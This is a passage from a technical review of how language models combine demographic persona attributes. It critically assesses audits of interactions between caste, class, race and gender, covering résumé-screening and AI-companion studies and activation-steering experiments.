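The first row confirms the main finding with a different design, and the second shows that the interaction is much weaker when "woman" replaces "transgender person". The third row adds a new finding, that caste and class interact in 12 of the 13 open models, although no combination that included caste interacted in more than four models in the main audit. Brahmins are traditionally the highest of the Hindu castes, and Dalits are the castes historically treated as untouchable.

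The interaction differs across the 12 models. Nine of the 13 give a poor working-class Dalit persona significantly more conscientiousness than the separate effects of caste and class add up to, and eight give it significantly less extraversion. But the interaction raises openness by 0.61 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 14B and lowers it by 0.47 in Mistral Small 24B. It significantly lowers depression scores in six models and raises them in three. Even the result for conscientiousness is hard to interpret as a change in one trait, because answers to its ten statements were only weakly correlated in most models.

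The yardstick is also lenient for caste and class. Moving from a rich Brahmin to a poor Dalit is a much larger change than moving up one step in age and class, so it probably has larger separate effects. Larger effects push answers closer to the ends of the scale, where rounding and ceilings can create interactions. Rahul and colleagues checked for this by fitting ordinal models to the three main combinations of gender identity and orientation, and the direction stayed the same. They did not run this check for caste and class.

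### Why an unflagged pair may still interact

The main audit contained too few personas of each caste to detect most interactions. Crossing 31 castes with six classes gives 186 combinations, with an average of about 54 personas each. The 12 combinations of gender identity and orientation average about 833 each, so random error is about four times as large for a combination of caste and class. Addis did not test the 47 combinations of caste and class that had fewer than 50 personas.

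Addis did test poor working-class Dalit personas, but flagged them in only two of the 13 open models on the separate statements and in none on the scale scores. The quartets then showed an interaction between these labels in 12 models. The two tests measure slightly different quantities, since the quartets start from a rich Brahmin persona and Addis compares each group with the additive prediction for the whole sample. Even so, the contrast shows that an unflagged pair is weak evidence against an interaction when the groups are small.

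The results also depend on whether researchers analyze the separate statements or combine them into scale scores. Poor working-class transgender personas depart from the additive prediction in all 13 open models on the separate statements, but in only seven on the scale scores. Departures on individual statements can cancel out when a scale combines them. Of all the pairs, Addis flagged an average of 55 on the separate statements, two and a half times as many as on the scale scores.

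Every persona in the main audit has all six attributes, so adding more personas would not reveal every kind of interaction. Addis did not flag 97% of pairs, but with this design, that result is compatible with the collapse that Rennard and Xypolopoulos found when they started from single-attribute prompts.

### New wording and new personas

Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit with two independent rewordings of every prompt, using 3,000 personas and 12 of the models. The rewordings changed the scenes, questions, answer labels and general instructions but kept the identity labels. At least two of four key combinations of gender identity and orientation still showed interactions in 10 of the 12 models under one rewording and in eight under the other.

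The direction of the interaction was less stable. In the main audit, 10 of the 13 open models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender personas than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Among the 12 models in the rewording test, seven did so with the original wording, five with one rewording and one with the other. The smaller sample may explain some of this drop, but the drop is large enough that one cannot tell from a single wording whether two identities compound or offset each other. The evidence that gender identity and orientation interact is stronger than the evidence that the interaction makes a persona seem calmer.

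In a separate test, five models rated 5,000 new personas with the original wording. On the separate statements, Addis again flagged all three main combinations in every model, but only 52% of all earlier flags reappeared. The other 48% were not necessarily false, because an interaction that only just passes the threshold in one sample has roughly an even chance of passing it again in another sample of the same size, and the new sample was half as large. A weak pair flagged only once remains tentative.

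A flagged interaction between two attributes may also depend on a third. For example, gender and class might interact only among older personas. When Rahul and colleagues planted a large three-way interaction in synthetic answers, Addis flagged all three pairs of the attributes involved.

### The same attribute alone and in a full persona

IndiPersona has no personas with only one attribute, so it cannot compare the shift an attribute causes alone with its average shift across combinations. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) measured both. The study built profiles of a model's user from eight cultures, six age groups and four genders, any of which could be left out, giving 9 × 7 × 5 = 315 profiles, including one with no attributes. It gave four models 300 real accounts of emotional experiences, presented as if the profiled user had written them. In one task,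 the models named the emotion in one word, which the researchers converted into intensities from 0 to 1 for eight emotions, including anger, fear and joy. In a second task, the models wrote a reply, which a separate system scored for empathy.

The averaged shift for "male" is the average difference between profiles with and without the word, with culture and age held fixed. If the attributes' effects add, the averaged shift equals the isolated shift. Otherwise, the difference between the two shifts is the average interaction of "male" with the rest of the profile. The table gives the shifts in anger for Llama-3-70B.

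| Attribute | Alone | Within full personas | Average interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | −0.005 | +0.003 | +0.008 |
| Female | +0.007 | −0.006 | −0.013 |
| Confucian culture | −0.035 | −0.041 | −0.006 |

When used alone, "female" leads the model to detect slightly more anger and "male" slightly less. Both effects reverse within full personas. Malik and colleagues conclude that combining attributes can weaken or reverse the expected pattern.

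The reversals involve very small shifts, however. The word "angry" has an anger intensity of 0.824, so a shift of 0.007 over 300 accounts is equivalent to changing two or three answers from a word with no anger to "angry". The isolated shift for "male" is equivalent to about two answers. A slightly different prompt could easily change that many, and Malik and colleagues do not test whether the isolated and averaged shifts differ by more than chance. The shift for Confucian culture is larger, equivalent to about 13 answers, and stays nearly the same in full personas.

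The averaged shifts also span a narrower range than the isolated ones. Across the six age groups and eight emotions, Llama's isolated shifts run from −0.033 to +0.031 and its averaged shifts from −0.021 to +0.015. Age may have less influence when a profile also gives culture and gender. But each isolated shift comes from one pair of profiles, while each averaged shift combines 45 pairs. Noisier estimates have wider extremes, so the range would narrow somewhat even if the effects added exactly. The sign changes and the narrowing are exploratory results, and repeating the isolated condition with many wordings would show whether they are real.

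### Race and gender in smaller audits

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested whether race and gender affect AI résumé screening. The study used 13 models from eight free AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model rated three invented résumés from 1 to 100, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. Copies of each résumé differed only in name and email address. The 18 names included three for each combination of two genders and three racial or ethnic groups, and each model rated each résumé three times per name. Each résumé also had a copy with no name.

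For the human resources job, the interaction between race and gender was significant in both the fast and slow versions of Gemini (p = 0.023 and 0.029). The table gives each group's average rating minus the average for the nameless résumé.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini fast, women | −6.0 | −4.8 | −5.4 |
| Gemini fast, men | −5.3 | −3.3 | −14.9 |
| Gemini slow, women | +2.0 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
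| Gemini slow, men | −6.4 | +0.8 | −1.6 |

In the fast version, the gap between men and women is less than two points for Black and Hispanic names, but white men score 9.5 points lower than white women. In the slow version, the gap is largest between Black men and Black women. The two versions belong to the same service and rated the same résumé, but they penalize different groups.

Webster treats these interaction tests as exploratory and does not correct for multiple tests. That caution is justified because testing 13 models on three résumés gives 39 possible interactions, and chance alone would make about two significant at the 5% level. A simple correction would require p below about 0.0013, which neither result meets. The nine ratings in each group also come from only three names, so one unusual name could create an apparent interaction. The number of ratings analyzed is unclear too,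 because the published statistics imply 108 per test, while 18 names and three runs produce 54.

Webster does correct one set of comparisons, but these test each of the six groups against the nameless résumé, not for interaction. The largest standardized effect that survives the correction came from the fast version of Mistral's Le Chat, which rated white men 6.3 points below the nameless human resources résumé. But that model also rated Black and Hispanic men lower than women of the same groups. Adding the averaged shifts for "white" and "male" to the overall average predicts a penalty of 5.8 points, so the interaction accounts for only about half a point.

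A model may also show no interaction between race and gender because it barely responds to any differences between candidates, including their qualifications. The fast version of Grok may be an example. It gave the human resources résumé the same average rating under every group of names. It also rated a fraud-prevention résumé 92 out of 100 for the human resources job, the same as the résumé written for that job.

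Wang and colleagues used a larger and more balanced set of personas in their audit of AI companions. They crossed five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age groups to make 300 personas, with 30 for each combination of race and gender. Three models answered questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness three times as each persona, and the researchers averaged the results. They fitted a separate regression for each combination of model and questionnaire, with product terms for race and gender.

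A joint test for any interaction between race and gender, rather than a separate test for each race, was significant in only one of the six regressions, the one for aggression in Ministral-14B (p < 0.001). The table gives the gap in aggression between women and men, calculated from the coefficients. Scores on the questionnaire range from 29 to 145, and a negative gap means that women score lower.

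| Model | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-14B | −3.3 | −6.4 | −4.4 | −10.7 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | −12.2 | −7.3 | −7.2 | −7.0 | −5.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | −7.4 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −2.6 |

In Ministral, the interaction between race and gender comes mainly from Hispanic personas, whose gap between women and men is 7.4 points wider than for white personas. Race has much larger effects in this model. For instance, Hispanic men score 24.6 points higher than white men.

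In GPT-5-nano, all four product terms are individually significant, but the joint test is not (p = 0.066). Each term compares a different group with the same white personas, so an unusually wide gap for white personas would make all four terms positive together. The four significant results are therefore closer to one finding than to four, and given the joint test, that finding remains uncertain. A test of white personas against all the others would have more power, but a researcher who chose that comparison after seeing these results would need new data to test it.

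Wang and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. Addis aims for a stricter standard, controlling the chance of even one false finding. Wang and colleagues also left any interaction between race and income out of their regressions, although income has some of the largest effects in the audit and the 300 personas would allow a test.

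### Why the counts are not comparable

The audits give very different impressions of how common interactions are, partly because they count different things.

| Audit | Outcome | Effect of a single attribute | Control of false findings | Status of the interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | jobs named by GPT-2 | "woman" against "man", with no other label | 5% level for each term | exploratory count across many jobs |
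| Rahul and colleagues | ratings of a described person | averaged over full personas | 5% chance of any false flag, higher with rounded answers | main pairing confirmed by quartets; weak single pairs exploratory |
| Malik and colleagues | perceived emotion and empathy of replies | measured both alone and in full personas | no test of the difference | exploratory |
| Webster | résumé ratings | averaged over names | none for interactions | exploratory |
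| Wang and colleagues | questionnaire answers as a persona | each race against white among men; women against men among white personas | Benjamini–Hochberg, with joint tests | one of six joint tests significant |

Kirk and colleagues found significant product terms in about a third of cases, while Addis flagged 3.0% of pairs. The difference does not show that interactions have become rarer since GPT-2, because Kirk and colleagues had thousands of completions for every sentence and tested each term at a 5% threshold. Their regressions also use log odds, where the additive prediction differs from the one for average ratings.

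The choice of correction can matter just as much when the answers are identical. Rahul and colleagues applied per-item regression to the separate ratings of the 13 open models. With a strict correction that limits the chance of any false finding, the regression flagged 52 to 185 of the 738 pairs as interacting, depending on the model. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, it flagged 184 to 423, or 25 to 57% of all pairs. Many of the additional flags are probably false, since this version of the test also produced many false flags in synthetic data. The share of pairs that an audit reports as interacting therefore depends on the strictness of the test as well as the model's behavior.

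## How identity cues combine inside the model

Researchers can look for where in the computation an attribute loses its effect by examining the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. A factorial audit cannot show this because it compares only the model's answers. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. The list at the last position of the prompt, which draws on all the earlier text, determines the next word. If two prompts differ only in an identity cue, subtracting one prompt's list from the other's gives a vector that represents the cue's effect inside the model.

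Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured activation difference vectors for cues that imply an identity without stating it, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of short conversations that end with a request for five film recommendations. Each set included a neutral version on the same topics. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the requests. The size of the activation difference often correlated with how much the recommendations changed, with coefficients up to 0.87.

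Each conversation that combined attributes had four user turns, such as two with race cues and two with gender cues. The race-only version kept the two race cues and replaced the gender cues with neutral remarks, and the gender-only version did the reverse. Each attribute therefore had the same number of cues alone as in the combination.

### Rebuilding the two-cue difference

This invented example uses lists of three numbers instead of thousands.

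| Conversation | Activations | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (1, 2, 0) | |
| Race cues | (4, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Gender cues | (1, 6, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Both | (3.5, 5.2, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.2, 1.5) |

If the race and gender differences added exactly, the combined difference would be (3, 4, 0). If each can have its own weight, the closest match to the actual combined difference is 0.83 times the race difference plus 0.80 times the gender difference, or (2.5, 3.2, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 1.5), is 35% as long as the actual combined difference, so the fit is 0.65.

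The real results are similar. With both differences, the average fit was 0.65, compared with 0.44 for the better single difference alone. The fit ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across models and pairs of attributes, which leaves 30 to 42% of the vector's length unexplained. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80. If the model had dropped one cue, that cue's weight would have been near zero.

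Yan and colleagues also report that using both differences improved all 6,185 fits. That is automatic, because a second adjustable term can never make a least-squares fit worse. The size of the improvement is more informative, as is another control. When they replaced the single differences with those from a different conversation about the same identities, the fit fell to 0.095. Part of that drop is expected because differences from one conversation set all subtract the same neutral activations. This shared subtraction alone would produce a fit of about 0.18 with four unrelated random lists.

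The low fit with another conversation's differences also suggests that much of the additive effect comes from the content of particular sentences, not a general representation of race or gender. Together, the race-only and gender-only versions contain all the cues in the mixed conversation, so remarks about unrelated topics, such as gardening and chess, might combine just as well. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate demographic content from the topics used to convey it.

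### Whether the recommendations fall short of addition

Two identity cues together appear to change the film recommendations by less than the sum of their separate effects. Yan and colleagues converted the plot summaries for each list of films into a vector that represents their meaning, then measured its distance from the neutral list's vector. In the three models tested this way, the distance for two cues was on average 28 to 38% below the sum of the distances for each cue alone. They conclude that the internal differences largely add, while the effects on behavior are sub-additive.

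A shortfall in distance does not establish this, because a combined shift can be shorter than the sum of the separate lengths even when the shifts add exactly as vectors, as with the anxiety and depression scores in the earlier example. Two equally long shifts at right angles produce a combined shift 1.41 times as long as either one, 29% below the sum of their lengths. However, right angles would not explain the shortfall here, because the measure is one minus the cosine similarity. For vectors scaled to length 1, that equals half the *squared* distance, and the squared lengths of perpendicular shifts add. Two small, equal shifts that add exactly would produce the observed shortfall only if they pointed in partly opposite directions, at an angle of about 106 to 112°.

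A more likely problem is that almost any change to a conversation will change some of the films. If irrelevant differences in wording produce a distance of 0.2, and race and gender cues each add 0.1, then each single-cue distance is 0.3. Their sum is 0.6, but the two-cue distance is 0.4, a 33% shortfall even though the cues' own contributions add perfectly. The sum counts the effect of irrelevant wording twice, just as adding two persona errors counts the population error twice. Yan and colleagues compare single cues with a baseline distance between neutral responses, but they do not correct for that baseline in the sum they test. White cues, which caused no significant shift in any model, still contribute their full distance to that sum.

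The internal test also lets the fit shrink each difference to match the combination, whereas the external test requires the combination to equal the full sum. In the three-number example, the squared lengths of the single differences are 9 and 16, which add up to 25, but the squared length of the combined difference is 18.7, or 25% less. By the standard applied to the films, those activations would be sub-additive too.

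The share of films associated with an identity is a better outcome because it can rise or fall and the neutral share can be subtracted. GPT-4o labeled the films by associated identity, and a human annotator agreed with 93% of its race labels, 83% of its gender labels and 63% of its age labels. One of two negative controls in the appendix based on these labels compares the share of films with both labels to the product of the two separate shares. The combined share was lower in 86 of 130 cases, so the models did not favor films that combine both stereotypes. This control measures how often labels occur together on a film, not whether the cues' effects add.

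The other control does test addition by applying the interaction formula from the minimum-wage example to the share of labelled films. For the first attribute's labels, none of the 90 interactions was significant after correction, and they averaged −0.0007. For the second attribute's labels, three of 90 were significant. These results give no sign of a general shortfall of about a third, but with 50 conversations per condition, the test could easily miss moderate interactions.

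### Race and gender cues in Llama

A separate analysis found some interactions by comparing mixed conversations with one another. The table shows how much the share of films with race or gender labels changed for Llama, relative to neutral conversations.

| Cues | Race labels | Gender labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black and female | +0.216 | +0.028 |
| White and female | −0.048 | +0.080 |
| Black and male | +0.004 | +0.140 |
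| White and male | −0.092 | +0.116 |

With female cues, replacing White cues with Black ones raises the share of race-labelled films by 0.216 − (−0.048) = 0.264. With male cues, it raises the share by 0.004 − (−0.092) = 0.096. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, +0.168, or about 0.8 of a film in a list of five.

The list for a Black woman mostly reflects race, and the list for a Black man mostly reflects gender. This resembles a collapse onto one attribute, with the surviving attribute changing between combinations, which a full crossing of the attributes can reveal. The length of the list may contribute, because with only five places, a film chosen for one cue often displaces a film chosen for the other. The shares of films chosen for each cue were negatively correlated in five of Llama's six combinations of race and gender.

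Such interactions were rare, with only 12 of 405 contrasts remaining significant after correction for multiple testing. Six were in Qwen3-14B, all involving adolescents, five were in Llama, and one was in Phi-4. Mistral and Qwen3-8B had none. Yan and colleagues corrected separately within 45 groups of tests. The 12 findings fall in seven of those groups, whereas chance alone would be expected to produce findings in about two. This is reasonable evidence that some interactions exist, but the pattern was not significant after correction when they pooled the models.

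They also write that perfectly additive effects in the second negative control can still produce a contrast like the +0.168. For exact values that is impossible, because the contrast adds two of that control's interactions and subtracts two others. If all four were zero, the contrast would be zero too. For a contrast of 0.168, at least one must be 0.042 or larger in magnitude. Judging from the published effect size, the standard error of the contrast is about 0.06, so an interaction of 0.042 would probably go undetected on its own.

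### Removing one cue's direction

If the model represents each cue as a direction in its activations, deleting one direction should remove that cue's influence. Yan and colleagues averaged the single-cue differences for each attribute, took out the part shared with the other attribute, and scaled the result to a vector v of length 1. While three of the models generated recommendations, they replaced the activations h at selected layers with

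h − s(v·h)v.

A strength s of 1 removes the component along v exactly. Higher strengths reverse it, and at 5 the reversed component is four times its original size. The table shows changes in the share of labelled films at the strength that most reduced the target attribute's labels.

| Model and cues | Direction removed | Strength | Its own labels | The other attribute's labels | Its own labels at strength 1 |
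|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | gender | 5 | −0.169 | +0.004 | −0.009 |
| Llama, race and gender | race | 2 | −0.030 | +0.002 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | race | 4 | −0.130 | −0.104 | −0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | gender | 5 | −0.030 | −0.128 | +0.018 |

In Mistral and Llama, the intervention left the influence of the cue it didn't target almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the influence of both cues, and removing gender affected age more than it affected gender. The intervention significantly reduced the target attribute's labels in seven of 18 settings, and in three of those seven, the other attribute's labels stayed the same.

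The cleanest result came from reversing the gender component in Mistral, since deleting it exactly barely changed the recommended films. The result is therefore stronger evidence that researchers can steer gender separately from race than that the original component caused the gendered recommendations. The spillover in Qwen3-8B does not show an interaction either, because two effects can be perfectly additive even when their directions overlap, and deleting one direction will then remove part of the other effect.

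### From isolated attributes to full profiles

These experiments implied identities through cues spread over several sentences. Persona prompts usually state identities directly, and in those prompts traits can lose much more of their influence. In full profiles, traits kept 2 to 10% of the effect they had alone in base models, and about 9 to 12.5% in the trained models for which Zhou and colleagues report a figure.

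If full profiles weakened every attribute's effect equally, researchers could correct for the loss by multiplying each isolated effect by the same factor. Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea, whether changes from training measured in short prompts carry over to full profiles. They estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect in short prompts, then used these multipliers, with one overall adjustment, to predict the trained model's responses to full profiles from the base model's. If the loss were uniform, these multipliers should work about as well as new ones estimated from the profiles.

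For traits added to a profile, the new multipliers predicted significantly better in four of six model pairs. They reduced the typical error in log odds from 0.83 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.32 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1. This suggests that the surrounding profile changes some attributes' effects more than others. The multipliers had no significant advantage when the researchers replaced an existing field instead of adding a trait. As before, the profile's length or the trait's position could explain this difference.

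In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested more directly how one attribute changes the influence of another. They gave a persona a country, the United States or India, and a preference about risk, planning or social life that was either relevant to the question or not. They then compared the effect of changing the country when the preference was relevant with the effect when it was irrelevant. If the effects of country and preference add in log odds, the ratio of the first to the second should be 1. In Qwen2.5, the ratio was 0.98 before training and 0.47 afterward, so after training a relevant preference roughly halved the influence of country. Training also lowered the ratio in Tülu, from 1.18 to 0.76, and in Qwen3, but raised it in Qwen3.5. The results for OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 were inconclusive. A control with non-demographic cues did not establish that demographic cues compete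 differently from other cues.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that personas grow more alike inside the model as their descriptions get more detailed. They averaged the final-layer activations over each persona's generated answers and measured the distances between personas. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.4 when personas had only age and gender to 7.6 with education added and 5.9 with two more attributes.

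They did not compare these distances with an additive prediction. If every attribute kept its isolated shift, the average squared distance should grow with each added attribute, as with the survey groups. Instead, it fell from about 221 to 41 (calculated from the published means and standard deviations), so the original attributes must have lost influence. The attributes may still combine additively at that reduced strength, as in the earlier example where every attribute lost half its weight.

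Bhattacharyya and colleagues also searched for attribute combinations that remained distinct and matched human answers well. In one task, gender with politics was stable in the large Qwen model, while politics with religion was not. They infer that attributes do not combine additively, because some that match human answers well alone match them poorly in combination. But adding two exaggerated shifts in the model's answers can also make a good match worse.

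### Where an attribute could disappear

Experiments with single-word identities suggest how an attribute travels through a model. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, asked three small models to answer test questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student". They then copied activations from a run with one identity into a run with another. Early layers built up information about the persona at the identity word, and middle attention layers carried it to the answer. The model could lose an attribute at either stage or when it produces its answer.

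| Explanation | Prediction for the combined persona's activations | Prediction for an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The model never encodes the attribute | They contain no trace of it | Copying in activations from a prompt that names it alone restores its effect |
| The model encodes it but gives it little weight | Its direction is present, but weak by the time the model answers | Strengthening that direction restores its effect |
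| The attribute is lost at the output | Its direction is near full strength up to the last layer | Reading the answer in a different way reveals its effect |

These models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Black" are the same whether or not "Republican" follows. If the combined persona answers only as a Republican, the model has lost an attribute that it encoded as fully as when the prompt names only that attribute. This counts against the explanation that the model never encodes the attribute, but the argument does not apply to an attribute that comes last in the prompt.

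Robbani looked for traces of combined identities in Mistral-7B, using 169 pairs of attribute values from Pew surveys. The study compared how far apart groups were in the model's activations with how far apart real groups were in their answers. In the best attention heads (the components that move information between positions), the correlation was about 0.6 for age with party and for education with income. It was 0.2 to 0.3 for race with religion, the two attributes that tend to lose influence in the comparison with real groups. These correlations do not show whether a head represents both attributes. If party accounts for most of the differences between real groups, a head that encodes only party could score well on age with party. A low correlation could also mean that the model represents race and religion clearly but places the groups at the wrong distances from each other.

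Information in the activations also had little influence on the model's answers. Replacing a persona's entire identity barely changed the answers, and the pairs that the model represented most accurately were not those with the clearest causal effect. A simple predictor trained on one attention head came 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. But it was almost useless for ranking groups on a given question, and averaging the real answers of other groups was more accurate. Most of the predictor's advantage therefore came from information about the question rather than the group.

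Loss at the output is plausible for film lists, because Llama's activations reflected both race and gender cues while its recommendations for Black men and women mostly reflected one. Loss at the output explains the survey results less well. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found similar rates of collapse when they read answer probabilities directly, and Zhou and colleagues also measured weak profile effects in answer probabilities, so the loss in those cases occurs before the model chooses any text. Encoding with little weight fits this evidence best, but none of these studies has traced both attributes of a stated persona from the prompt to a survey answer.

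The film experiment cannot fill that gap, because its users mention a holiday and then ask for films without asking the model to answer as someone else. Repeating its activation analysis with "Black", "Republican" and "Black Republican" personas on Pew questions would test this directly. When the answer to the combined persona reflects only one attribute, the weight of the other would show where it was lost. If that weight is already small in the layers that determine the answer, the model has down-weighted the attribute. If both weights are near 1, the loss occurs later.
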